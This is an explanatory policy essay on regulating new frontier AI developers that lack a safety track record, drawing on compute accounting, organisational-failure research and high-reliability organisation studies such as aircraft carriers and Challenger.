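# How oversight regimes should treat new frontier AI developers with no safety track record

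## Who are the new frontier developers, and what is missing when a firm has no record?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A handful of companies have released several generations of these models, and governments have begun to supervise them. By August 2026, three US states had passed laws on how frontier developers manage severe risks, and the federal government was regularly holding back releases based on criteria it had not specified, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026).

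An entrant is any organisation that trains or releases frontier AI for the first time. Entrants include the new companies that keep arriving and some older companies moving into the field from other businesses. A regulator can examine an established developer's record, but it has to decide how far to trust an entrant without one. It could apply lighter rules to entrants than to established developers, the same rules, or stricter ones.

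### Models, computing power and companies

Toner and Fist, who ran a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI, point out that "frontier" has two meanings in the policy literature. It can mean the models at the edge of what AI can currently do, which change as the field advances, or every model above some level of danger, however old. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) leans towards the second meaning. It defines frontier models as those that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The definition includes "could" because many precautions have to be taken before anyone knows what a model can do. The first meaning matters more for new developers, because a new company joins the frontier by catching up with the leaders.

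Danger is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers have looked for something they can count. The usual choice is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOPS is a different unit, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains: it measures how fast the hardware runs.) A common rule of thumb for language models is

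training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That matches the estimate of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26, about 22 times as much.

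Compute works as a yardstick because models trained with more of it generally score better on tests, but it has become less reliable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes the growing importance of reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, and of the computing power a model uses while answering. Outsiders also often have to guess how much compute was used to train a model. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch infers compute from test scores, and when it tried this on models with known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

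A model-based rule imposes duties on a company for any model trained with more than, say, 10^26 FLOP. An entity-based rule imposes duties based on features of the company, such as its revenue or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer entity-based rules. They point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's failed 2024 bill. They also argue that some of the worst failures, such as letting a foreign power steal a research secret or hiring a saboteur, are not properties of a model. Their sample trigger covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year.

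That last clause matters for entrants because a test based on revenue would miss a company that has sold nothing, and a test based only on last year's spending would miss a company in its first year of heavy spending.

### Four kinds of entrant

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the clearest example of a well-funded start-up without revenue. Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that SSI raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with no income or product. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, and that SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months. By late August the company had raised a total of $7 billion, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil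 revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that its first model might be close.

Like SSI, Thinking Machines Lab has a founder from an established developer, but it has also released a model. Mira Murati, a former OpenAI executive, founded the company, which raised $2 billion before it had any model or product. Its first model, Inkling, came out in July 2026, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. Inkling is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run a copy and modify it. The company says Inkling is not the strongest model available, which the software developer and blogger Willison takes as an admission that it is not a frontier model. On a strict reading, then, Thinking Machines is not yet a frontier developer. But it is already training more powerful successors, and a regulator would presumably rather start dealing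 with it now than later.

Some new developers are large firms from other industries. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, includes one from the chipmaker Nvidia, at 1.8 × 10^25, and Metabrain, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, at roughly 1.1 × 10^25. Both used training compute on the scale of GPT-4, far less than Grok-3, and neither would put a company near the frontier today. But they show that a firm with enough money can reach a scale that only a few laboratories had reached in 2023. Aramco also has a safety record of a sort, from decades of operating hazardous refineries and pipelines.

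The fourth kind is a foreign developer of downloadable models, such as Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the open-weight Kimi series. The version number of its Kimi K2.5 suggests that the company has experience, but regulators in Washington or Brussels may have no dealings with it even while copies of its models run on machines in their jurisdictions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, cites another Chinese company, DeepSeek, as evidence that small organisations can also build influential and potentially risky models.

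The kinds also overlap. Thinking Machines used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the last phase of Inkling's training. A count of Inkling's own training operations would leave out the computation Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Ball and Ramakrishnan list whether to include the computing power behind synthetic data in the total as one of the unsettled questions of compute accounting.

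### What an inspector can see on the first day

A developer's track record is the evidence about its safety that comes from its own past operations and conduct. It covers outcomes (accidents and near misses), practices (the tests the developer ran and the promises it kept) and dealings with regulators (how candid it was and how quickly it reported problems). A new developer starts out short of all three kinds of evidence, but to different degrees.

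The evidence available to an inspector depends on when oversight begins. *The California Report* notes that different quantities become measurable at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but test results require a model, and effects on the public appear only after release. An inspector who visits SSI before its first release can examine its plans, staff, security and finances, while one who first visited Thinking Machines on the day Inkling came out could have examined a finished model.

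Outcomes are the emptiest part. No accidents in no releases is no evidence, and the position improves slowly. Suppose every release carries the same unknown chance *p* of a serious accident, independently of the others. After *n* releases without one, the highest value of *p* that the record still allows, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, solves

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

*p* could still be as high as 0.95 after one clean release, and as high as about 0.26 after ten. Nobody thinks the real risk is close to that high, but the calculation shows how little a clean record can prove about rare disasters, even for an established developer. Its assumptions also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because each generation of models can do things the previous one could not.

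Near misses happen more often than accidents, so people can learn from them sooner if someone records them. *The California Report* favours mandatory incident reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users, but warns that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory. A new developer with no reported incidents may have had none, or may have no system for noticing them.

A newcomer has the most to show in its safety practices. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of test before release: the company's own evaluations, testing by four independent organisations, and a study that fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to bring out their worst capabilities. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. The company's *Inkling Model Card* adds that the tests covered chemical,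 biological and cyber dangers, as well as manipulation and flattery in ordinary conversation.

This is real evidence, and an inspector could ask the outside testers what they found. But it covers only one release, and the company drew the conclusion itself. The comparison with existing models is also a poor safety standard if those models are already too dangerous.

Outsiders can add a little more information within days. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish research group, examined Inkling's public summary of its training data four days after publication. AIAL's *Inkling* (2026) gives the summary about 87 for transparency but only 46 for the clarity of its general information. An inspector can learn something about a company's paperwork from such scores, but hardly anything about its laboratory.

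Promises are harder to judge, because a new company has not yet had the chance to keep them. They usually appear in a safety framework, a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. An entrant can write a good framework in a few weeks by copying from the leaders' versions, but an inspector cannot see whether it would follow the policy when a delay became expensive. A track record is not always reassuring. ARI holds that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises in the past two years. That counts against trusting a company merely because it is old, but because those three have records, a regulator at least knows which promises they weakened or sidestepped.

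A developer has no record of candour towards regulators until it has dealt with them. SSI published no research in its first two years, and for much of that time its website had little beyond a mission statement and a hiring page. This leaves an inspector with nothing to check, though such silence is not a sign of bad faith.

A new firm has no record of reporting honestly, and this gap may matter more than its lack of a record on outcomes, because much oversight depends on what companies report about themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical means of verifying training compute. Inspectors therefore have to rely on the compute figure a new firm reports, even though nobody has tested the firm's honesty.

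An oversight body can partly make up for a missing record by asking a new developer early for figures that someone else also holds. *The California Report* notes that whoever operates the computing facilities may be able to confirm a compute figure, so a cloud provider's records could be a first check on whether the developer reports accurately.

### Lighter, equal or stricter

The case for lighter rules is about competition. Paperwork, audits and legal advice cost a small company about as much as a large one, so heavy rules protect companies that can already afford to comply. Toner and Fist warn of regulatory capture, in which powerful incumbents shape the rules to their own advantage. Ball and Ramakrishnan credit a high spending trigger with sparing start-ups and reducing the pressure towards a concentrated market. This argument is good for small companies but much weaker for a company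 with $7 billion, and because frontier training is so expensive, many entrants will look more like SSI than like a garage start-up.

Those who favour equal rules can argue that the harm a model does depends on its capabilities and who gets hold of it, regardless of the developer's age. *The California Report* makes a similar point when it cautions against customary company-level tests. A headcount rule could exempt DeepSeek, and even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by that measure, while the rule would cover a very large company from another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

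The case for stricter rules at first rests more on the regulator's ignorance of an entrant than on suspicion of it. If the possible harm is severe and hard to undo, extra checks at the start are justified because they give the regulator information it already has about other developers. It can drop the checks as the firm builds a record. Ball and Ramakrishnan supply a premise for this argument, though they do not draw the conclusion. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's own processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. If safety depends on the firm, then the risk from an unknown firm is also unknown. Whether new operators have more accidents is a separate, empirical question.

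"Stricter" can mean either holding newcomers to a higher safety standard or requiring more proof that they meet the same standard. The second is much easier to defend, and it is compatible with much of what advocates of equal rules want.

Any of these policies needs tools to put it into practice, such as compute thresholds, licences and staged deployment. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation that triggers legal requirements, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. A licence is official permission that the law requires for an activity or a release. Anderljung and colleagues raised the possibility of licensing the deployment of frontier models and perhaps their development too. Staged deployment means releasing a model to successively larger groups, or for riskier uses, with each step depending on the results so far.

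Established developers already go through something like staged deployment. At the US government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that its capabilities could be assessed before the public launch on July 9, 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). An open-weight developer has less room to do this, because nobody can recall a model's weights once strangers have copied them. Its stages have to come before it releases the weights. Thinking Machines, for example, previewed a lighter model, Inkling-Small, in July but withheld the weights until it had finished testing.

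## Why do new organisations fail more often than old ones?

Extra checks on newcomers would be easier to defend if new organisations tended to be badly run. Sociologists have studied a related question, how long organisations last, since 1965. That year, Arthur Stinchcombe's handbook chapter "Social Structure and Organizations" used the phrase "liability of newness" for the tendency of organisations to fail most often when they are youngest. Later researchers counted closures in many industries and mostly found the same pattern. But a firm that closes has not necessarily hurt anyone, so whether the finding is relevant to safety regulation depends on why young firms close.

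### Roles, rewards, strangers and customers

Stinchcombe gave four reasons to expect new organisations to fail early. First, their staff have to learn jobs that nobody there has done before, whereas a recruit to an old organisation can learn from colleagues. Second, someone has to invent those jobs, work out how they fit together and decide what to reward. Stinchcombe wrote that this process has "high costs in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency", as quoted in the blog post *Liability of Newness*. Third, the staff are mostly strangers who don't yet know whose judgement to trust. Fourth, the organisation has no ties to outsiders. Singh and Lumsden (1990) point out in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* that it has to win customers from competitors those customers already know.

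Suppose a tester at an AI developer discovers, two days before a release, that the model gives useful help with a cyberattack. At an established developer, the tester probably knows who can delay the release and how that person reacted last time, whereas a tester at a new company may be the first person there to ask who has that authority.

Stinchcombe thought the burden was heaviest for new types of organisation, because nobody has done the jobs before. That probably described frontier AI developers better a few years ago than it does now. SSI and Thinking Machines, whose founders came from OpenAI, can hire people who have already tested and released several generations of models. An oil company that moves into AI has decades of practice at running an organisation, but many of the jobs in its AI division are new to it.

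The chapter also contains an argument for early oversight that is unrelated to failure. According to *Social Structure & Organizations*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's summary of the chapter, organisations take on features of the society in which they form and often keep them despite later efforts to change. Stinchcombe was mainly describing whole types of organisation, but *Unpacking the Liability of Aging* (Ruef, 2002) notes that individual organisations also lock into the structures of their early years. If this holds for AI developers, a regulator will find it easier to get a company to set up a safety team with real authority when it has fifty employees than when it has five thousand.

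### Reliability and its price

Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave a second explanation in 1984. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that produce much the same quality every time (reliability) and can explain how they reached their decisions (accountability). An organisation can do both only if its structure is reproducible, meaning that it works in roughly the same way from one day to the next. Reproducibility grows with age as staff learn their jobs and outsiders get used to dealing with the firm. Organisations without it tend to disappear, so death rates fall with age.

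The habits that make an old organisation predictable also make it hard to change, so selection favours organisations that change slowly. Ruef describes two ways this inertia can harm a firm. Its surroundings may change until its strengths no longer suit them (obsolescence), or it may accumulate rules, sunk costs and entrenched leaders until it works badly even if its surroundings stay the same (senescence). Changing late is also risky, especially when an organisation changes its goals and not just its products.

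Hannan and Freeman's theory explains why old organisations behave consistently, which helps an inspector predict what they will do, but consistency only improves safety if the routine is good. This matters when comparing entrants with established developers, because frontier AI changes quickly and routines can become unsuitable. An established developer may, for example, have a well-practised procedure for testing chatbots and reliably apply it to agents that can act for days without supervision.

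### Do death rates really fall with age?

Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Hannan tested the idea in 1983 on American labour unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers. All three populations showed a liability of newness. Small organisations also died more often, but age still had an effect after allowing for size. The pattern differed between organisations that dissolved and those that were absorbed in mergers. This distinction matters for AI start-ups because a large company may buy one for its staff or models, and a purchase at a high price should rarely count as a failure.

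More recent figures for ordinary businesses show similarly high failure rates. Gottschalk and Müller (2022) cite one set of firms in which only about half survived four years, and another in which a third survived ten. *Establishment Exits in Germany* (2012), which covers West Germany from 1975 to 2006, finds that establishments up to five years old were substantially more likely to close than older ones, though exit rates eventually rose again among the oldest.

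A falling death rate does not prove that individual organisations improve, because the weak ones may die first. If half of a hundred new firms have a 30 per cent chance of closing each year and the other half a 5 per cent chance, and neither group ever improves, 17.5 per cent of the firms close in the first year. By the sixth year most of the weak firms have gone, and the closure rate among those left is about 9.5 per cent. Singh and Lumsden raise this objection, though they also report that Hannan still found death rates falling with age in models that allowed for hidden differences between firms.

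A regulator should care which explanation is right. If firms learn, a period of close supervision gives them time to improve, and the supervisor might speed that up. If the weak ones merely drop out, supervision reveals which firms are weak but doesn't improve them. In these studies, firms drop out because they are commercially weak, so even if every such firm were gone, some of the survivors could be careless.

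### The honeymoon

Brüderl and Schüßler (1990), in *Organizational Mortality*, found a different pattern, known as the liability of adolescence, among firms registered with the Munich chamber of commerce. Few failed at the very beginning, and the failure rate rose to a peak before declining. Mahmood, in *Survival of Newly Founded Businesses*, found much the same pattern for new establishments across a range of industries. Mahmood fitted a log-logistic curve, which can describe either a risk that falls from the start or one that rises to a single peak, so the method did not force the result.

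In 1991, Mark Fichman and Daniel Levinthal attributed the delay to a new organisation's endowment, its starting stock of money, goodwill and other resources. While the endowment lasts, the firm can survive poor results, and its backers are still inclined to believe in it. The firm is in danger if the endowment runs low before it has learned to support itself.

Ruef complains that researchers usually inferred the endowment from the curve without measuring it, and suggests instead that new firms often put off their riskiest steps, such as hiring staff or delivering a first product, for months or years. Each step can expose a weakness in the idea or in the founders. An early period without failures might therefore mean only that the firm has not tried anything difficult yet. SSI went more than two years without releasing a model, so it had very few occasions to fail in public.

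If the endowment matters most, the warning sign for a supervisor is the date the money runs out. If delayed steps matter most, it is the first large training run or the first release, however much money the company has. The two could coincide when a company short of money rushes out its first product.

### A thousand ventures from the first day

Part of the disagreement comes from when researchers start counting a firm's age. Most studies used official registers, which list firms only after they have got through their first struggles. Aldrich and Yang argued for a better design in *What Did Stinchcombe Really Mean?* (2012), then set out to observe businesses from the moment somebody began working on them.

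*“The liability of newness” revisited* (Yang and Aldrich, 2017) used an American survey that screened 31,845 adults in 2005 to find people who were starting a business, then interviewed the founders every year until 2011. The interviewers asked about 52 kinds of business activity and the month each happened. Yang and Aldrich excluded businesses that had missing data, had done nothing or were already more than five years old, which left 1,030. About half of these ended during the study.

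The risk of failure was highest at the start, at about 3.1 per cent a month, and had halved by the fortieth month. The risk for the Munich firms had peaked at 1.8 per cent. Yang and Aldrich conclude that registers miss the worst period. This convincingly explains why the Munich rates were lower, but it does not fully explain why they rose. If risk falls steadily from the first day, a researcher who starts counting in month six should see a lower risk that is still falling. Something else must have protected newly registered firms for a while, perhaps the money that founders had put in just before registering.

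Yang and Aldrich then asked what separated the survivors from the rest. Of the conditions at the start, only two made a statistically significant difference:

- Founders' experience in the same industry lowered the failure rate by about 10 per cent for five years of experience and 20 per cent for ten.
- Money invested in the first year also helped, but the effect vanished once Yang and Aldrich took later investment into account.

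Neither general management experience nor having started other businesses helped. Founders who had worked together before did no better, which does not fit well with Stinchcombe's point about strangers. But only 8 per cent of the ventures had such founders, and more than half had a single owner, so the survey was a weak test of how teams of strangers behave.

Founders' later actions mattered more. When Yang and Aldrich analysed each group of activities separately, preparing a business plan was associated with a 26 per cent lower failure rate, retaining a lawyer with a 30 per cent lower rate and retaining an accountant with a 32 per cent lower rate. The reduction was 38 per cent for joining a trade association and 46 per cent for signing an ownership agreement. Registering with a government body was also associated with a lower failure rate, but the effect was no longer significant when all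 the activities were in the same model.

Some of these associations probably reflect reverse causation, because founders who can tell that a business is going well have more reason to pay a lawyer. Yang and Aldrich controlled for revenue and for whether the business was covering its costs, which removes part of the problem, but neither measure would capture a founder's private sense of the prospects.

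Scale is the bigger difficulty in applying these findings to AI. The median venture had about $700 of investment in its first year. SSI's $7 billion is ten million times as much, so the percentages should not be carried over. The more modest lesson, that a firm's prospects depend heavily on what it builds after it is founded, is more likely to apply to both. For a regulator, it suggests that the procedures a company has set up after a year are more informative than a famous founder and a large bank balance on the first day.

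### One model for both curves

In 2011 Gaël Le Mens, Hannan and László Pólos showed how a single process could produce either curve. They treated a firm's capital as a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by a partly unpredictable amount in each period:

capital(*t*) = capital(*t* − 1) + performance(*t*) + chance.

Capital here means everything that keeps the firm going, including goodwill. The firm fails when its capital reaches zero. Performance is the average change in capital during a period. It is usually negative at first because a new firm spends more than it earns. It improves as the firm learns.

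A hypothetical firm starts with 5 units of capital. Its performance is −1 in the first period and improves by 0.2 each period after that. Each period also brings a random gain or loss, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens to the firm if its luck is average up to each period, and the probability that a single bad draw in that period will make it fail.

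| Period | Performance | Expected capital at the end | Risk of failure in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 0.003% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 3.2 | 0.07% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 2.6 | 0.5% |
| 4 | −0.4 | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| 5 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 7 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.5% |

In period 1 the firm fails only if it suffers a random loss of 4 units (four standard deviations), which almost never happens. By periods 5 and 6 a loss of 2 units is enough to make it fail. After that the firm earns more than it spends and its capital recovers. The firm is safest in period 1, even though it performs worst then, because its endowment covers the losses.

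The table understates the total risk of failure because real firms can have several bad periods in a row. After five periods, expected capital is 2 and the separate shocks add up to a standard deviation of about 2.2, so at least 19 per cent of such firms will have failed by then.

Suppose instead that a firm has only 1 unit of capital, breaks even in its first period and learns at the same speed. Its risk of failure along the expected path is 16 per cent in period 1, 11.5 per cent in period 2 and 5.5 per cent in period 3. This pattern is the liability of newness. The risk is highest at the start because the firm has little capital to draw on while it learns. The model reconciles the two curves because a larger endowment postpones failure. That would fit the difference between Yang and Aldrich's shoestring ventures and the registered firms of Munich, though neither study tested the model directly.

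A later version, *Organizational Obsolescence, Drifting Tastes, and Age Dependence in Organizational Life Chances* (2015), extends the approach to old firms that fail because customers' tastes have changed. Tastes can change quickly in frontier AI, where a model that would have led the field when training began may be ordinary by the time it is ready.

### What a very large first round does

Billions of dollars in starting capital would seem to solve the problem. If the firm in the table started with 10 units and everything else stayed the same, its expected capital would never drop below 7 and its risk of failure would be close to zero.

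But AI companies raise money in order to spend it, as SSI plans to do on computing power, so more capital tends to come with larger losses. Suppose the firm's starting capital and first-period loss both double, to 10 units and 2 units, while its loss still shrinks by only 0.2 a period. Its risk of failure stays below 0.1 per cent through period 4 but reaches 16 per cent by period 6, and in period 8 it runs out of capital even with average luck. Compared with the smaller firm, its risk is lower at first and much higher later.

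Survival therefore depends on the size of the endowment relative to how fast the organisation spends it (the "burn rate") and how fast it learns. Ruef cites figures from the internet boom around 2000 suggesting that more than half of internet start-ups would use up their capital within two years. AI companies can raise more money before that happens, and the good ones presumably will. In the model, much then depends on persuading investors again, when the company may have little to show them.

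Age is therefore a poor guide to when a well-funded entrant is under most strain. A rule that closely supervised every new company for two years from its founding could expire while the company's initial funding still protected it. New banks, which must start with a reserve of capital, also tend to fail some years after opening. For AI developers, it would be better to count from the first frontier training run or the first release. A supervisor could also ask how many months the company's remaining money would last.

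### From closed firms to public harm

All these studies measure the death of organisations, which is different from harm to other people. Gottschalk and Müller remark that business failure is generally little cause for concern, because the people and money can move to something more productive. A start-up that trains one model, finds no customers and closes counts as a failure, though it may have harmed nobody outside it, and a profitable developer counts as a survivor even if its model helps someone make a biological weapon.

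So a high failure rate among new firms is not evidence of a high accident rate. Any link depends on whether the causes of failure also cause accidents, and some of the causes Stinchcombe identifies apply to accidents more than others do.

People who are still learning their roles could cause accidents, because somebody who has never had to shut down a training run or respond to the theft of a model is more likely to do it slowly or wrongly. Working among strangers could also cause accidents, if a junior tester does not trust a manager enough to report a doubtful result, or if two teams each assume the other has checked the security settings. The need to invent roles and rewards is perhaps the most worrying for AI. A company that has not decided who can veto a release will decide under pressure, and if it pays bonuses only for launching products, its staff will have a reason to favour release.

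A lack of customers can make a new company fail, but a model that few people use has fewer chances to do harm. Having few customers could still cause accidents indirectly by pushing the company to release a model early. Ties to other outsiders affect safety more directly, since an independent researcher who finds a flaw needs to know whom to contact, and a new company may not have anyone handling such reports.

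*Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness* (Singh, Tucker and House, 1986) compared internal and external causes of failure in voluntary social service organisations. It found more support for a lack of external legitimacy, meaning acceptance by outside institutions, than for poor internal coordination as the source of early deaths. If the same were true of AI start-ups, most of their failures would come from the cause less related to accidents, which would weaken the case for stricter rules. Charities differ greatly from AI laboratories, so the result should not settle the matter, but it does show that a regulator cannot treat every failed start-up as a sign of internal disorder.

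Survival is equally weak evidence of safety. Hannan and Freeman's selection process favours organisations that are reliable in ways customers and investors can see, such as providing a service that works every day. Customers and investors cannot see a one-in-a-hundred chance that a release leads to a disaster. The market may therefore remove unreliable chatbots quite efficiently while leaving dangerous laboratories in business.

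The two subjects overlap only when a firm is close to failing. A company in the same position as the firm in periods 5 and 6 has a strong reason to cut staff who bring in no revenue and to release a model before testing is complete. Nobody in this literature measured whether firms do this, but the incentive is clear enough for an inspector to check for it. If the company closes, copies of an open-weight model stay on other people's machines, with no developer left to warn users about newly discovered flaws. The weights of a closed model become an asset that creditors may want to sell, just when the security staff are looking for other jobs.

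## How do organisations learn to run dangerous technology reliably?

Research on business failure cannot show how a new developer might become safe. In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, instead looked for organisations that ran hazardous technology every day with very few serious accidents, and studied how they worked. They began with air traffic control, the power grid of the utility Pacific Gas & Electric and the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. Colleagues later studied the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Researchers now call these high-reliability organisations.

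### What the crews did

Aircraft carriers are the most useful of these cases for understanding newcomers, because their crews are young and constantly changing. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that a ship replaces almost its whole crew about every forty months.

A good example of redundancy is the arresting gear on an aircraft carrier, the cables that stop a landing jet. Four engines below deck control the cables, and a separate team sets each engine for the weight of the incoming aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the jet's hook can tear off, and if it is too light, the jet can roll off the end of the deck. Staff in two other places repeat the settings aloud while as many as a dozen people listen for mistakes. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, which took about a million settings, with no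 recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. But nobody logged the errors that crews caught in time, so there is no way to know how often the cross-checks prevented a loss.

Even the most junior sailor on the deck can stop flight operations without asking anyone, and must do so when something looks wrong. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish false alarms. In 1991, La Porte and Paula Consolini described more broadly how authority shifts with conditions: in quiet periods the crew follows the chain of command, at busy times decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and in an emergency everyone switches to a rehearsed plan.

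In 1999, Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld tried to describe the state of mind behind these practices. They thought people in reliable organisations worry about small failures, resist simple explanations, watch operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises and let expertise outrank seniority. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability* summarises their examples of the first habit, which include a sailor who was commended for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded every aircraft, and an engineer who was given champagne for admitting a costly mistake. They also drew on Amy Edmondson's finding that better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors because their nurses felt free to speak up. If AI companies are similar, an inspector should not be alarmed when a new developer's incident reports increase during its first year.

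Nearly everyone aboard an aircraft carrier is learning a job while teaching a junior. Rochlin and colleagues think this constant training helps explain carriers' safety record, because newcomers keep questioning routines that a settled crew would stop noticing.

### How long it took

A company could copy most of these practices into its written policies in a week. For example, it could write a rule that lets any employee halt a release, but the rule would have little effect until staff had seen a colleague use it without being punished.

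The US Navy had been learning to operate carriers since the 1920s, and much of what it knew was not in its manuals. Rochlin and colleagues found that the written procedures recorded past errors and how to avoid them, but gave little help with coordinating thousands of jobs. Each crew learned this coordination at sea, during a practice period called a workup. The crew spent many weeks handling single aircraft, then many more with gradually busier decks. When the Navy cut one ship's workup by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a difficult exercise, and the risks to people and equipment visibly increased.

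The team did not time each practice separately, but it saw how much a new ship's early performance depended on the rest of the fleet. When one brand-new carrier left the shipyard, its crew could not yet arrange aircraft on the deck properly. On the *Carl Vinson*, also a fairly new ship, nobody could recall a reportable arresting-gear error in the first 70,000 landings. Its crew was new to the ship, but the Navy could supply chief petty officers who had done the same work for years on similar ships.

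The Soviet Union was then fitting out its first large carrier without any such people. Rochlin and colleagues expected its navy to need several workups of two or three years each before it approached Western performance, and they expected deaths along the way. If "several" means three, that is six to nine years. They had no way to test this forecast, but it suggests how much they valued inherited experience.

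### Accidents that good practice may not prevent

The Berkeley researchers were partly answering the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* (1984) argued that some technologies will produce disasters however well people run them. Perrow meant systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. If the system is also tightly coupled, a failure spreads before anyone can step in, so Perrow expected small faults to eventually combine into a large accident.

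Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open, an indicator light led the operators to think it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling because they took their instrument readings to mean that the reactor had too much water. Perrow also argued that complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, that tight coupling requires strict obedience to a central plan, and that one organisation cannot have both. La Porte and Consolini's account of crews switching between modes is a direct and fairly good reply to this argument.

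Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of close calls in the archives, although the military had looked like a high-reliability organisation because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

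The alarm was itself a safety device, and Sagan argued that redundancy adds complexity as well as protection. He also found that people hid mistakes to protect their careers, and that official inquiries tended to blame an operator rather than the system. If he is right, organisations with clean records learn less from close calls than it appears.

La Porte replied that the Berkeley group had only described how some organisations managed to be so safe, and had never promised that others could copy them. Weick and colleagues made the stronger claim that attentive staff could understand more of a complex system and loosen its coupling. Air traffic controllers loosen it by following rules that keep aircraft miles apart, which leaves time to correct an error. An AI developer has a similar choice when it decides whether to keep a new model on its own servers, where staff can switch it off, or to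 publish the weights.

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise both camps. They object, among other things, that reliability differs from safety, since every part of a system can work as intended and the whole can still cause an accident. The Berkeley team also picked organisations that were already safe, with no matching set of unsafe ones, so it could not tell which habits made the difference. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a later retrospective on the field, Roberts acknowledges that the early work covered only parts of organisations. A study of an excellent flight deck, for example, might not reveal that the admirals above it were cutting the training budget.

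Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, argues that some accidents are unavoidable because engineers can have good reasons for beliefs that turn out to be false. This third explanation may fit frontier AI better than Perrow's. In 1988 a large piece of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines jet in flight because engineers had been wrong, on reasonable grounds, about how metal fatigue spreads through a fuselage. Downer expects more accidents of this kind in newer technologies, where people have had less time to find out which of their assumptions are false. Good habits would not prevent the first such accident, though they would help a company learn from it. The argument also applies to established developers whenever they build something unlike their earlier models.

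### When experience teaches the wrong lesson

Long practice can also make an organisation less safe. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how this happened at NASA. On the space shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged one of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttle returned safely, engineers calculated that the ring had a margin of safety, and NASA accepted the risk. Rings were damaged again on later flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal.

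On the night before *Challenger*'s launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, the company's own managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died in the launch. Vaughan concluded that most of the people involved had followed the rules, but had gradually expanded what they considered acceptable, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

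NASA did much the same thing again with insulating foam. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) recounts how a piece of foam damaged a booster during a flight of the shuttle *Atlantis*, but NASA did little to investigate because the mission succeeded. Within months another piece fatally damaged *Columbia*. A NASA volume (2006) includes an essay by Vaughan, who had worked for the board that investigated *Columbia* and looked for the causes of such accidents in the organisation as well as in individual mistakes.

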